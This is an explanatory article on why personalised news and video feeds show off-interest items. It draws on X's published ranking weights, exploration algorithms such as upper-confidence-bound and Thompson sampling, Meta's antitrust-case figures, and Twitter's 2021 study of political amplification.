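# Off-interest recommendations in personalised news and content feeds: causes and evidence of their effects

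## How personalised feeds work and what counts as off-interest material

A personalised feed is a list of posts, articles or videos that software selects and orders separately for each user. Platforms such as X, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube open on one, as do many news apps. The software, called a recommender, picks a few dozen items from a pool that may hold millions, based mainly on records of the user's past activity. Older social networks used a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

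*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviewed 228 industry papers whose methods companies had tried on live users. It found that recommendation on news and music platforms mainly aims to keep people on the service longer and bring them back, because time spent there leads to subscriptions and advertising views. Such systems therefore aim for engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Yet users regularly see off-interest material, which is items that seem to have little to do with their interests, such as subjects they have never looked at, posts by strangers and things they have asked not to see.

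### One request, from pool to screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for its default "For You" feed, so outsiders can trace how it handles a request (X, 2026). In August 2026 the company added the numerical settings that determine which signals count most, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Most of the figures below come from the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the August code with the help of AI.

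When a user opens the app, the system loads their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers a few thousand candidate posts, mainly from two sources. A store of recent posts supplies those by accounts the user follows, and a search across the whole network finds posts by other accounts. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

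To search strangers' posts, the system compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network turns the user's history into a vector, and another turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total means high predicted interest. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a post at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.74 for a user at (0.9, 0.1), and a post at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18.

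A larger model next estimates how likely this particular user is to take various actions on each remaining candidate. X listed fifteen actions in May 2026. Most are friendly or neutral, such as liking, replying, watching a video or following the author, but four are hostile: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the model made about sixty predictions per post. The system combines them into a weighted sum:

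score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Friendly actions have positive weights and hostile ones have negative weights. In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and "not interested" −43.2. The last figure comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code.

The following example uses invented probabilities. A newspaper that the user follows posts a story, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a tap on "not interested". The story scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. An account the user doesn't follow posts something provocative, with a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". This post scores 0.01 + 0.20 − 0.086, or about 0.124. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow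 by 0.75, which reduces it to 0.093. The provocative post still ranks higher, although the user is five times less likely to like it and twice as likely to tap "not interested". Ordering items by predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking.

After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. When one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. To add variety, the system also marks down posts that closely resemble each other. An exploration step can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The system then takes the top 50 posts, removes any that fail checks for spam, violence and the like, and delivers 35, mixed with advertisements and suggested accounts. According to Social Media Today, the average X user sees 20 to 30 feed posts a day. A single request returns more than that, so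 the average user is unlikely to see posts near the bottom of the list.

Other platforms use the same broad process, though the details differ. Zou and Sun list the usual stages as recall (gathering candidates), coarse ranking, fine ranking and re-ranking. Companies split the work this way because a slow, accurate model cannot score every available item while the user waits.

Platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of an earlier version of the formula. On Mick's reading, X had changed the weight of "not interested" to −55.72 and that of a like to 0.708 by early December 2026.

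### Three senses of off-interest

An item may fall outside a user's interests because of its subject, because of who posted it, or because the user does not want it.

- **Unfamiliar topic.** The user has shown no interest in the subject. Someone who reads about football and cooking gets a video on restoring old clocks.
- **Unfollowed source.** The item comes from an account the user never chose to follow, such as a stranger's recipe for lentil soup.
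- **Unwanted item.** The user says the item is unwelcome, or would say so if asked. Graphic footage of a road accident is a common case.

An item can fit some of these descriptions but not others. The stranger's recipe suits a keen cook. The clock video is on a new subject and may also come from a stranger, yet the user might watch it to the end and look for another. An old friend, whom the user follows and likes, can post a furious thread about the owner of their football club. The topic is familiar and the user chose the source, but they would much rather have missed the thread.

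The distinction affects what anyone can measure or fix. Researchers can check whether a source is unfollowed against the user's list of followed accounts. Whether a topic is unfamiliar depends on how finely they divide topics, since clock restoration is new to someone whose interest is labelled "cooking" but perhaps not to someone whose interest is labelled "hobbies". To find out whether an item is unwanted, they have to ask the user or infer it from behaviour, and the two methods often give different answers. Switching to a chronological feed would remove posts from strangers but not a friend's angry thread that the user doesn't want to see.

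### What people say and what they do

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, use the standard terms for this difference. Stated preferences are what users say they want, for example in a survey or a settings menu, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. Platforms rely mostly on behaviour because they can collect data on it without asking users, and no user would tolerate rating every item.

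Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of interest. A person who stops at a picture of an accident leaves much the same record as one who stops at a picture of a friend's baby, and a reply written in anger is still recorded as a reply. Kim and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that separates fast, automatic decisions from slow, reflective ones, and argue that provocative or emotional posts trigger the fast kind.

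In their own study, 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard scores as unreliable. The study doesn't measure how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out four volunteers who didn't show it. Two other studies found a similar mismatch between users' values and their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to values they chose, and the order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research on 715 X users in which posts that conflicted with a user's declared values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them.

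Stated preferences are not necessarily true ones, because people answering a survey may describe the reader they would like to be or the one they think the researcher would approve of. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by asking participants to design a feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves. Some signals fall between stated preferences and behaviour. For example, a tap on "not interested" is a recorded action, but its purpose is to tell the platform what the user prefers.

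### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The best-known complaint about personalisation is that it shows people too little unfamiliar material. In 2011 Eli Pariser, of the American campaign group MoveOn.org, published a book about the "filter bubble". In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build separately for each person. In a TED talk that year, transcribed by digitalcast.jp, Pariser added that people don't decide what gets into their bubble or see what the filters leave out. In its notice for a London lecture, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), LSE asked readers to imagine a world in which they "never discover new ideas".

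Pariser's evidence was largely anecdotal. The example in WNYC Studios' radio interview *The Filter Bubble* is two acquaintances who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got investment tips. This shows that two people received different results, but not that either saw a narrower range of things than before, or than they would have seen without personalisation.

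Pariser told The Marginalian that Netflix's formula would choose a film that a viewer will rate four over a film with an even chance of a five or a one. Any system that ranks by expected rating would do the same, because the second film's expected rating is only three. Such a system will keep passing over risky choices unless its engineers build in exploration, which means sometimes showing items of uncertain appeal to learn about the user or the item.

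People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably; the host of the WNYC interview, for example, introduced Pariser's book as a warning about echo chambers. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees that is caused by personalisation. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, and they may have built it themselves. A private chat group of party activists is an echo chamber even though no recommender is involved. A video feed that personalisation has narrowed to carp fishing is a filter bubble but not an echo chamber, because it has little to do with opinions. Since the definition of a filter bubble includes its cause, a narrow feed alone does not prove one; the researcher also needs some idea of what the same person would have seen without personalisation. In their encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles*, Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025)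 also separate the two concepts, and note that empirical work has cast doubt on whether filter bubbles exist and how much they matter.

Critics thus accuse feeds both of showing people only more of the same and of showing them things they never asked for. Both criticisms can be true of the same feed, because exposure diversity, the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints a person is actually shown, can rise on one count while it falls on another. For example, if 25 of the 35 posts in a feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow and all 25 are about one political scandal, the feed has many unfollowed sources but little variety of topics. Pariser made both complaints in the same interview, calling a Like "a poor proxy" for what people would actually like to see.

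### Kinds of evidence and how to read their numbers

Eight kinds of study bear on whether feeds narrow what people see, and on what off-interest material does to them.

| Kind of evidence | What the researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models and simulations | Write down rules for users and recommender, then work out the consequences | What would happen if people and systems behaved this way? |
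| Platforms' live tests | Give randomly chosen users different versions of the system (an A/B test) | Does a change to the recommender alter what users do on that platform? |
| Algorithm audits | Collect and compare a system's outputs | What does the system favour, and does that match what users say they want? |
| Exposure measurements | Record what real users see | How varied are people's feeds in practice? |
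| Surveys | Ask users about their feeds | What do people notice, and what do they object to? |
| Controlled experiments | Put volunteers in front of a recommender the researchers control | Does a particular selection change choices or opinions in that setting? |
| Field experiments | Change people's actual feeds, often for weeks | Does the feed affect attitudes and behaviour in ordinary life? |
| Studies of publishing | Track what creators and newsrooms put out | Does ranking change what there is to recommend? |

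Experiments on attitudes commonly report their results in standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of an outcome across people. Suppose a study measures affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, on a scale where the SD is 20 points. An effect of −0.1 SD then means that people with the altered feed ended up two points less polarised, on average, than people with the ordinary one. If the answers follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile.

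The margin of error matters as much as the estimate. If it ran from −0.22 to +0.02 SD in this example, the result would be compatible with a fall of more than four points and also with no fall at all, so reporting "no effect" would overstate the evidence. The size of an SD also depends on the sample. In a more uniform group with an SD of 10 points, the same two-point change would be 0.2 SD.

Platforms more often report the results of their own tests as a percentage change in a measure such as watch time. Zou and Sun note that at industrial scale even a 1% improvement can bring substantial commercial gains. Readers can't convert that percentage into standard deviations unless the platform also discloses how widely watch time varies between users. Without that information, they can't directly compare a 1% gain in a company's test with a 0.1 SD effect in an academic experiment.

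## Why recommenders show material far from a user's known interests

Some causes of off-interest recommendations are features that engineers build knowing they will bring in material from outside a user's established interests. Others are side effects of how a recommender estimates what a user likes. The table lists eight common causes and the sense in which the resulting items are usually off-interest.

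| Cause | Deliberate? | Usual sense of off-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from unfollowed accounts | Yes | Unfollowed source |
| Exploration of the user's tastes | Yes | Unfamiliar topic |
| Trial exposure for new items | Yes | Unfollowed source, sometimes an unwanted item |
| Diversity rules | Yes | Unfamiliar topic, or one the user cares less about |
| Inference from similar users | No | Unfamiliar topic |
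| Fallback to popular items | No | Unfamiliar topic or unwanted item |
| Stale or shared histories | No | Unwanted item |
| Misread signals | No | Unwanted item |

More than one cause can apply to the same item. When a stranger uploads a video on a subject the user has never watched, the recommender may show it to test both the video and the user's taste.

### Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow

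Facebook and Instagram once showed people mainly their friends' posts. Both now search the whole platform for posts a user might like, and most of what appears in their feeds comes from accounts the user has neither friended nor followed. The best public figures are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case that the Commission brought against Meta, the owner of both apps, and lost. The opinion cites Meta's internal data, most of it from January 2025.

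| Measure (United States) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Change in friends' share of time over two years | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
| Change in short videos' share of time over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

None of these figures measures the share of content from unfollowed accounts. Subtracting friends' content from 100% would overstate that share, because a user may also follow a newspaper or a singer. The court found that Americans spend most of their time on Instagram watching Reels, its short videos, and that Reels come entirely from unfollowed accounts, so these accounts must take up more than half of that time. It also found that Facebook's main feed now mostly displays content from unfollowed accounts.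 TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time on its For You feed, but that figure includes any videos there from accounts they follow.

Platforms deliberately show users strangers' posts, partly to make up for a shortage of posts from friends. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, people began sending personal news to group chats instead of posting it publicly, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show. Friend lists also aged, and many now consist largely of people the user once knew from college or met at a party. Faster mobile data and better AI also made it practical to find an appealing video among millions, and TikTok attracted users with a feed that did this.

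The court found that the change was "a response to consumer preferences", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. It inferred these preferences from users' behaviour. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, the judge contrasted the videos that draw users to the apps with "whatever users might say they desire". Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because the public version blacks out much of the surrounding text. Pixel Envy suspected that Meta's experiments had measured quantities such as time spent, not how people felt about what they saw.

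The content that users see from outside the accounts they follow may soon include material that AI generates for them individually. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described two existing pools of content, one from friends and followed accounts and the other from creators the user doesn't follow. He expected the company's image and video models to add a third, "nearly infinite" pool of personalised content.

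### Exploration of the user's tastes

Recommenders learn only from data on items they chose to show, as Mahajan (2023), an engineer at Meta, explained in the talk *Exploration in Recommender Systems*. If a recommender never shows someone a woodworking video, its data can't show whether they would enjoy one. An earlier conference talk, also titled *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), described the resulting loop, in which well-known items get more exposure, new and niche ones remain undiscovered, and users get more of what they already know.

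Exploration weakens the feedback loop, but each uncertain item takes a place that a safer one could have filled. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must decide how long to keep testing them. In a feed, each topic corresponds to a machine, and showing an item on that topic corresponds to a play. The reward might be 1 if the user watches the item and 0 if they scroll past.

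Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple solution called the upper-confidence-bound rule. After trying every option once, it always picks the one with the highest score:

score = mean reward + √(2 ln n / n_i)

Here n is the total number of plays so far, n_i is the number of plays of this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is an allowance for uncertainty, which is large for an option with few plays and shrinks as evidence builds up. This idea is usually called "optimism under uncertainty" (*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, 2026).

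Suppose a system has shown a user football 100 times, with a mean reward of 0.30, and pottery twice, with a mean reward of 0.20. The total n is 102, and its natural logarithm is about 4.62.

- Football: 0.30 + √(9.25 / 100) = 0.30 + 0.30, or about 0.60.
- Pottery: 0.20 + √(9.25 / 2) = 0.20 + 2.15, or about 2.35.

The rule shows pottery, although the user has liked it less so far, because two showings are too few to be sure it is the worse topic. Auer and colleagues proved that a gambler who follows this rule loses little in the long run compared with always playing the best machine. The total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

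The short run matters more to a person looking at a feed. If pottery continued to earn 0.20 on average, the rule would show it 56 more times in a row before football's score was higher again. Most people would have closed the app by then. Trying every option once is also impractical on a service with thousands of topics or millions of videos. The proof assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, but people's tastes change. Experimenting can also reduce engagement in the short run. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement.

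Production systems therefore explore more gently. One simple method usually picks the option with the best results so far, but picks a random one with a small fixed probability. At 3%, about one post in a feed of 35 would be random. Auer and colleagues showed that a fixed probability keeps wasting the same share of choices, even after the system has learned which options are poor. Lowering the probability over time can fix this, but the method then performed badly unless they tuned it well.

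Another approach, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for each option's success rate. It draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest value, so an uncertain topic is picked some of the time instead of every time. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling often does better in practice than upper-confidence-bound methods and takes much less computing.

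Some platforms now use language models to choose which unfamiliar topics to show a user. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system on a short-video service with billions of users. The system groups videos into clusters by topic. A language model takes two clusters from a user's history and proposes others that the user hasn't watched. A second model scores these proposals by how people with similar histories reacted to earlier proposals, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones. In one example, people whose clusters covered photography and dogs responded better to wildlife documentaries than to boats. An ordinary recommender then picks individual videos from the chosen clusters.

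The engineers added the second model because the first sometimes responded to hard-to-interpret combinations of clusters by suggesting topics with no logical connection to anything the user liked. Deliberate exploration can therefore also produce accidental mismatches. The same service already had milder variants of the upper-confidence-bound rule in production. One arranges topics in a tree, and another adds an uncertainty estimate to a neural network's predictions.

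Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested a system that writes short descriptions of a user's interests. For each known interest, a language model adds related but novel ones. On each request, the system picks one known and one novel interest at random and looks for matching videos. These videos then go through the normal ranking, which favours familiar material, so those from novel interests may never be shown. Videos from novel interests received 41% fewer impressions than those from known ones.

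### Trial exposure for new items

An item can be untested even when its topic is familiar. A football fan's feed might include a football clip uploaded ten minutes ago that nobody has watched yet. The 2022 talk *Exploration in Recommender Systems* treats showing such items separately from exploring a user's tastes, because the system is learning about the item.

Without trial exposure, new items may never reach an audience. Zou and Sun describe this problem on shopping platforms, where a system that relies on recorded interactions can leave newly listed products underexposed for long periods because they have few or none. X's exploration step for little-seen posts is one remedy.

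How often a system shows a new item depends on the success rates it is set to treat as likely before it has any data. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on the games platform Roblox, where software chooses which picture to show for each game. Thompson sampling usually starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies an average of 50%. Real success rates are much lower. If the best existing picture succeeds 9% of the time, a random draw between 0 and 100% will beat it in about 91% of cases, so an untried picture almost completely replaces it.

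This does harm mainly because large systems are slow to correct it. They usually process feedback in batches, often two to eight hours apart, and a new item still counts as untried until the next batch arrives. In a simulation, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added a picture with a 1% success rate to five others with rates of 5% to 9%. The standard assumption produced 8,034 successes, compared with 8,798 for a version that put the new picture's chance of beating the current best at 1%. In their live test on Roblox, they set this chance at 3% for some games and 10% for others.

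Feeds are also showing newer posts. Meta reported in July 2026 that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's main feed was less than a day old, more than double the proportion a year earlier. A system has less evidence about a day-old post than about one that has circulated for a month, so most viewers won't want some of these posts. Not all of them were shown to test viewers' reactions, since Meta also said that its models can now identify good new videos as soon as people upload them.

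### Rules that force variety

Ranking by predicted engagement alone can fill a feed with one subject. If the 20 highest-scoring posts for a user are all about football, a feed of 20 posts will contain nothing else. A diversity rule might allow only eight of them and give the other 12 places to lower-scoring posts, which may cover one of the user's lesser interests or a subject they have never looked at. X similarly lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

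*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate rule at Meta. The system shows people a list of interests it has inferred about them and lets them add or remove entries. When someone adds painting, for example, the system boosts videos about it, which could flood the feed without a limit. A counter therefore tracks how much painting the user has recently seen. The boost weakens as the count rises, but the count fades over time, so the interest later becomes eligible for new videos. In a six-day experiment, updating the counter in real time and recalibrating the limit reduced Meta's measure of days with flooding by 15.4%, compared with a version that updated the counter daily.

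A diversity rule can add an odd-looking post to a feed even when the system's estimate of the user's interests is accurate, because the feed already contains enough of what the user likes most.

### Inference from similar users

The remaining causes are unintended. Many recommenders find people with histories similar to the user's and recommend what those people watched. Meta (2026) told investors that its systems had until then used "statistical patterns of what types of people engage with what content". Such a system can work without analysing the content, and it can make useful connections that no editor would think of.

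Recommending what similar users watch also leads to mistakes about individuals. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people who watch videos about vegetable growing also watch videos about repairing caravans, compared with 50 of every 1,000 users overall. Gardeners are then six times as likely as the average user to watch caravan repairs, so the recommendation looks sensible. But the other 700 gardeners have shown no interest in caravans, and to many of them the video will seem unrelated to anything they watch.

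Vector search works in much the same way, because a system that learns its vectors from behaviour places items close together when the same people engage with them. In part of their system, Guo and colleagues required a candidate to match the subject of the user's interest as well as lie near the user's past activity, since an item can be close to someone's behaviour and still be off topic.

Inference from similar users and exploration both mainly produce unfamiliar topics. An exploring system shows a user material on caravan repairs to collect data on its uncertain appeal, whereas a system relying on similar users shows it because it predicts that the material will appeal to the user.

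### Popular items when data are thin

A new user has little or no history, so the recommender has to rely on what people in general like. One simple method blends the user's own record with the average for everyone. Suppose 40% of all users watch a famous singer's clips when they see them, and the system gives this average the same weight as 20 personal observations. If a new user skips the first two clips, the estimated chance that they will watch the next one is (0 + 20 × 0.40) / (2 + 20), or about 36%, only slightly below the average. It would take 180 skips in total to bring the estimate down to 4%.

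Engineers choose this kind of fallback deliberately, and it is often the best guess available. As a side effect, it shows people material outside their interests, especially if their tastes are unusual. A newcomer who only wants videos about medieval music may first have to scroll past a lot of football and celebrity news.

Extra personalisation often can't help new users. Wang, Huang and colleagues' system creates a description of a user's interests only after enough qualifying views. A platform can also have little data on a long-standing user's interest in particular subjects because, as Zou and Sun point out, each person interacts with only a tiny fraction of what a large platform offers.

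Popular topics can also dominate the predictions of a more advanced model. Before settling on two separate models, Wang, Liu and colleagues tried training their language model directly on a score for predicted user approval. The model soon learned which words scored highly, and frequently predicted "cat", "BTS" (a Korean pop group) and "toys".

### Histories that are out of date or belong to several people

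A user's history can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what they want now. Someone who compared prams in March may not need one by autumn. Wang, Huang and colleagues asked users what was wrong with the interests their system had written for them. Two of the four main complaints were that the interests were outdated and that the system had inferred them from occasional activity.

The system's design contributed to the delay. Writing a new description takes time, so when someone opens the app and their description is missing or out of date, the system starts writing a new one but doesn't wait for it to finish. The new description is ready for a later visit.

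Stated preferences can become outdated too. In the system that Guo and colleagues described, inferred interests may expire when the user's activity no longer supports them, but an interest the user has added stays until they remove it. This prevents the software from overriding users' choices, but someone who adds "marathon training" and later gives up running has to remember to delete it. Lists of followed accounts also become outdated, so a user may no longer want posts from old friends they chose to follow.

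Feeds sometimes show old interests by design. Wang, Huang and colleagues drew interests at random partly to bring back dormant ones, because the service's normal ranking strongly favoured recent activity. The user sees the same pram video whether the designers meant to revive the interest or the system failed to detect that it had ended.

Shared accounts cause a related problem, since the recommender receives one history for several people. Suppose a parent watches only crime dramas and a child watches only cartoons, and the system represents these tastes as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both watch equally often and the system averages their activity, the account's vector is (0.5, 0.5). A crime drama at (1, 0) and a cartoon at (0, 1) would each score 0.5, but an animated crime series at (0.7, 0.7) would score 0.7 and rank first, even though neither viewer has shown an interest in animated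 crime series. More capable models can represent several interests at once, but they may still fail to identify who is watching.

### Signals that the system misreads

People often view content that doesn't interest them. Guo and colleagues had 393 users rate the interests that Meta's system displayed to them, and the users rated about 88.5% as accurate across 7,261 ratings. For 41% of the interests they rejected, users said they had viewed such content without being personally interested in it. Another 29% had been passing interests, and 21% were of no interest.

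Roughly 5% of the displayed interests were thus topics that people had viewed but didn't care about. The share may well be higher among all the inferences Meta uses, because the system displays only some of them and filters out those with little supporting activity.

The survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues also suggests that even an accurate summary of what someone watched will sometimes fail to predict what they want next. They showed people three videos from their viewing history, with a label the language model had written for the group. Over 80% of those who remembered the videos said the label described them very or extremely closely, but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject.

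The choice of engagement signal can also change which videos a recommender favours. Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users who had declared an interest liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched it and 9.90% of the others, but spent 10% less time on each matching video. A recommender that counted only viewing time would therefore favour videos outside the declared interests, even though users liked them less often. The comparison doesn't show why users spent longer on those videos, because the two groups of videos may have differed in length or style.

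Replies are an especially unreliable sign of interest, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Suppose a recommender gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (invented weights, but in the same ratio as in X's August code). The user has a 10% chance of liking a post about their hobby and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an irritating post, the chances are 2% and 8%. If the recommender multiplies each chance by its weight and adds the results, the hobby post scores 0.2 and the irritating post scores 0.82, so the irritating post ranks higher.

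- Hobby post: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20.
- Irritating post: 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.82.

The irritating post scores four times as high. With these probabilities, it ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than about 1.14 likes, so lowering the weight of a reply would help only if the change were drastic.

Another remedy is to give signs of dislike a negative weight, but such signs are rare. If the user had a 1% chance of tapping "not interested" on the irritating post and no chance of doing so on the hobby post, a tap would have to count more than 62 times as much as a like for the hobby post to rank first. This rarity may be one reason why X gives its negative signals such large weights. The penalty also depends on people using the button. If someone replies angrily and scrolls on, the system records only the reply.

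## What engineers, users and outsiders can find out about why an item was shown

A platform's engineers can inspect the whole recommendation system, but often can't say why the system predicted that a particular user would respond to a particular item. Outside researchers can't inspect most of the system. Users see the finished feed and sometimes a one-line reason for an item, which they can't check.

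| Who is asking | What they can examine | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Code, logs, the trained model, experiments | Why the model made a particular prediction |
| Outside researchers | Published code, public posts, data that the platform or the law makes available | What the trained model does for real users |
| Users | Their own feed and any reason the platform displays | Whether the displayed reason is the real one |

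### What engineers can trace

An engineer with the logs can tell exactly which predictions made an item rank high, but not as easily why the model made them. In the earlier example of X's ranking, the logs would show that the provocative post ranked high mainly because the model predicted a 4% chance of a reply, but it is hard to explain why the model predicted 4%.

According to the newsletter helloai, Twitter's older ranking system used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, so they could at least name the inputs. X reports that it has since removed all of them. The current model learns from the sequence of a user's actions, and the individual numbers in its vectors have no assigned meaning. It looks up these vectors by hashing, which turns an identifier into positions in a fixed-size table. Unrelated identifiers can share a position, so part of what the system has learned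 about one account may come from another.

Engineers can delete an action from a user's history and run the model again, but the results may not point to a single cause. Suppose a user has watched two pottery videos, and a third needs a score of 0.05 to enter the feed. It scores 0.09 with both views in the history, 0.08 with either one and 0.02 with neither. Deleting either view alone leaves the video in the feed, but deleting both removes it. Engineers can't test every combination of deletions in a long history, because even 100 actions have about 10³⁰ subsets.

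An item's place in the feed also depends on what else was available. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so engineers can reproduce a score, but the later steps that space out similar posts depend on those candidates. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the system may also keep up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when the user refreshes. A post can therefore appear because of a score calculated before the user's latest tap.

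The system keeps changing. Mick recorded X changing the weight of "not interested" at least four times between August and early December 2026. An engineer investigating an August recommendation in December would need the weights and model version from August.

The feedback loop described earlier makes causes even harder to trace. If a feed has shown someone many provocative posts and few calm ones, their replies partly reflect that selection. To separate the person's taste from the system's influence, an engineer would need to know how they would have behaved after seeing a different feed, which no log records.

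### What an experiment can measure: Twitter's political study

Engineers can measure a change's average effect more easily than they can explain why a particular item was shown. An A/B test assigns users to groups at random, which roughly balances the groups' tastes and histories. But the cause of a reliable average effect may still be unknown, as Twitter's own researchers found in a study of political posts.

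*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) uses an experiment that began when Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016. Twitter kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed, and the researchers compared them with a sample of 4% who had the personalised feed. The Conversation gives the group sizes as 11,617,373 and 46,470,596 users.

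The researchers counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated how much further a set of tweets travelled in the personalised group:

amplification = (share of personalised group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 10% of the chronological group and 15% of the personalised group, their amplification was 50%.

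The first analysis covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. In six countries, personalisation amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Leaving out senior members of government produced similar results.

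However, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification among individual politicians. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap, and each person counts only once towards a party's reach. Suppose parties A and B have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in a chronological group and 200 in a personalised group of the same size, an amplification of 100%. If nobody in the chronological group sees both politicians from the same party, each party reaches 200 people there. If party A's audiences don't overlap in the personalised group either, it reaches 400 people, an amplification of 100%. If 100 people in that group see both of party B's politicians, party B reaches only 300, an amplification of 50%.

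Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than moderate ones in the same country. A second analysis covered tweets linking to political articles in American news outlets, and its results depended on who rated the outlets. With AllSides ratings, partisan sources had more amplification than centrist ones, and the right had marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes Media ratings, the partisan left had noticeably lower amplification than the rest.

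The comparison had two weaknesses. People with chronological feeds still saw tweets that users with personalised feeds had shared, so the groups influenced each other. The researchers thought this probably made their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study had changed over the years, partly because of the experiment.

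None of this established why the right gained more. In its post about the study, Twitter called the cause "a significantly more difficult question" than the pattern. The ranking system might favour one side through its design. It might also apply the same rules to everyone but rank posts higher for something that one side's politicians or supporters do more often, such as provoking replies. Either would produce the same gap between personalised and chronological feeds, so engineers would have to vary parts of the ranking system separately to tell them apart. Even then, users might change their behaviour in response. Gizmodo reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said of people's interactions with algorithms that "we can't model for that".

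The figures describe Twitter in the spring and summer of 2020. The company has since changed owners and replaced the ranking model, so the figures are not evidence about X's current feed.

More recently, engineers at X acted on a suspected cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor. According to 404 Media (2026), Bier said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a smaller change. For original posts whose author and reader follow each other, it adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. Bier didn't define ragebait or say whether X had compared randomly chosen groups, so readers can't judge how much of the fall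 came from the new weight.

### What X's published code reveals

Twitter first published part of its feed code in 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Sol Messing, a researcher at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, called the code highly redacted and incomplete but saw no sign that it was inauthentic. Many readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reported that the code didn't show how the company used it. Readers also couldn't work out real effects from the published multipliers. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimated that the boost for paying subscribers might raise their reach to less than double or more than four times the normal level, depending on the user and the tweet.

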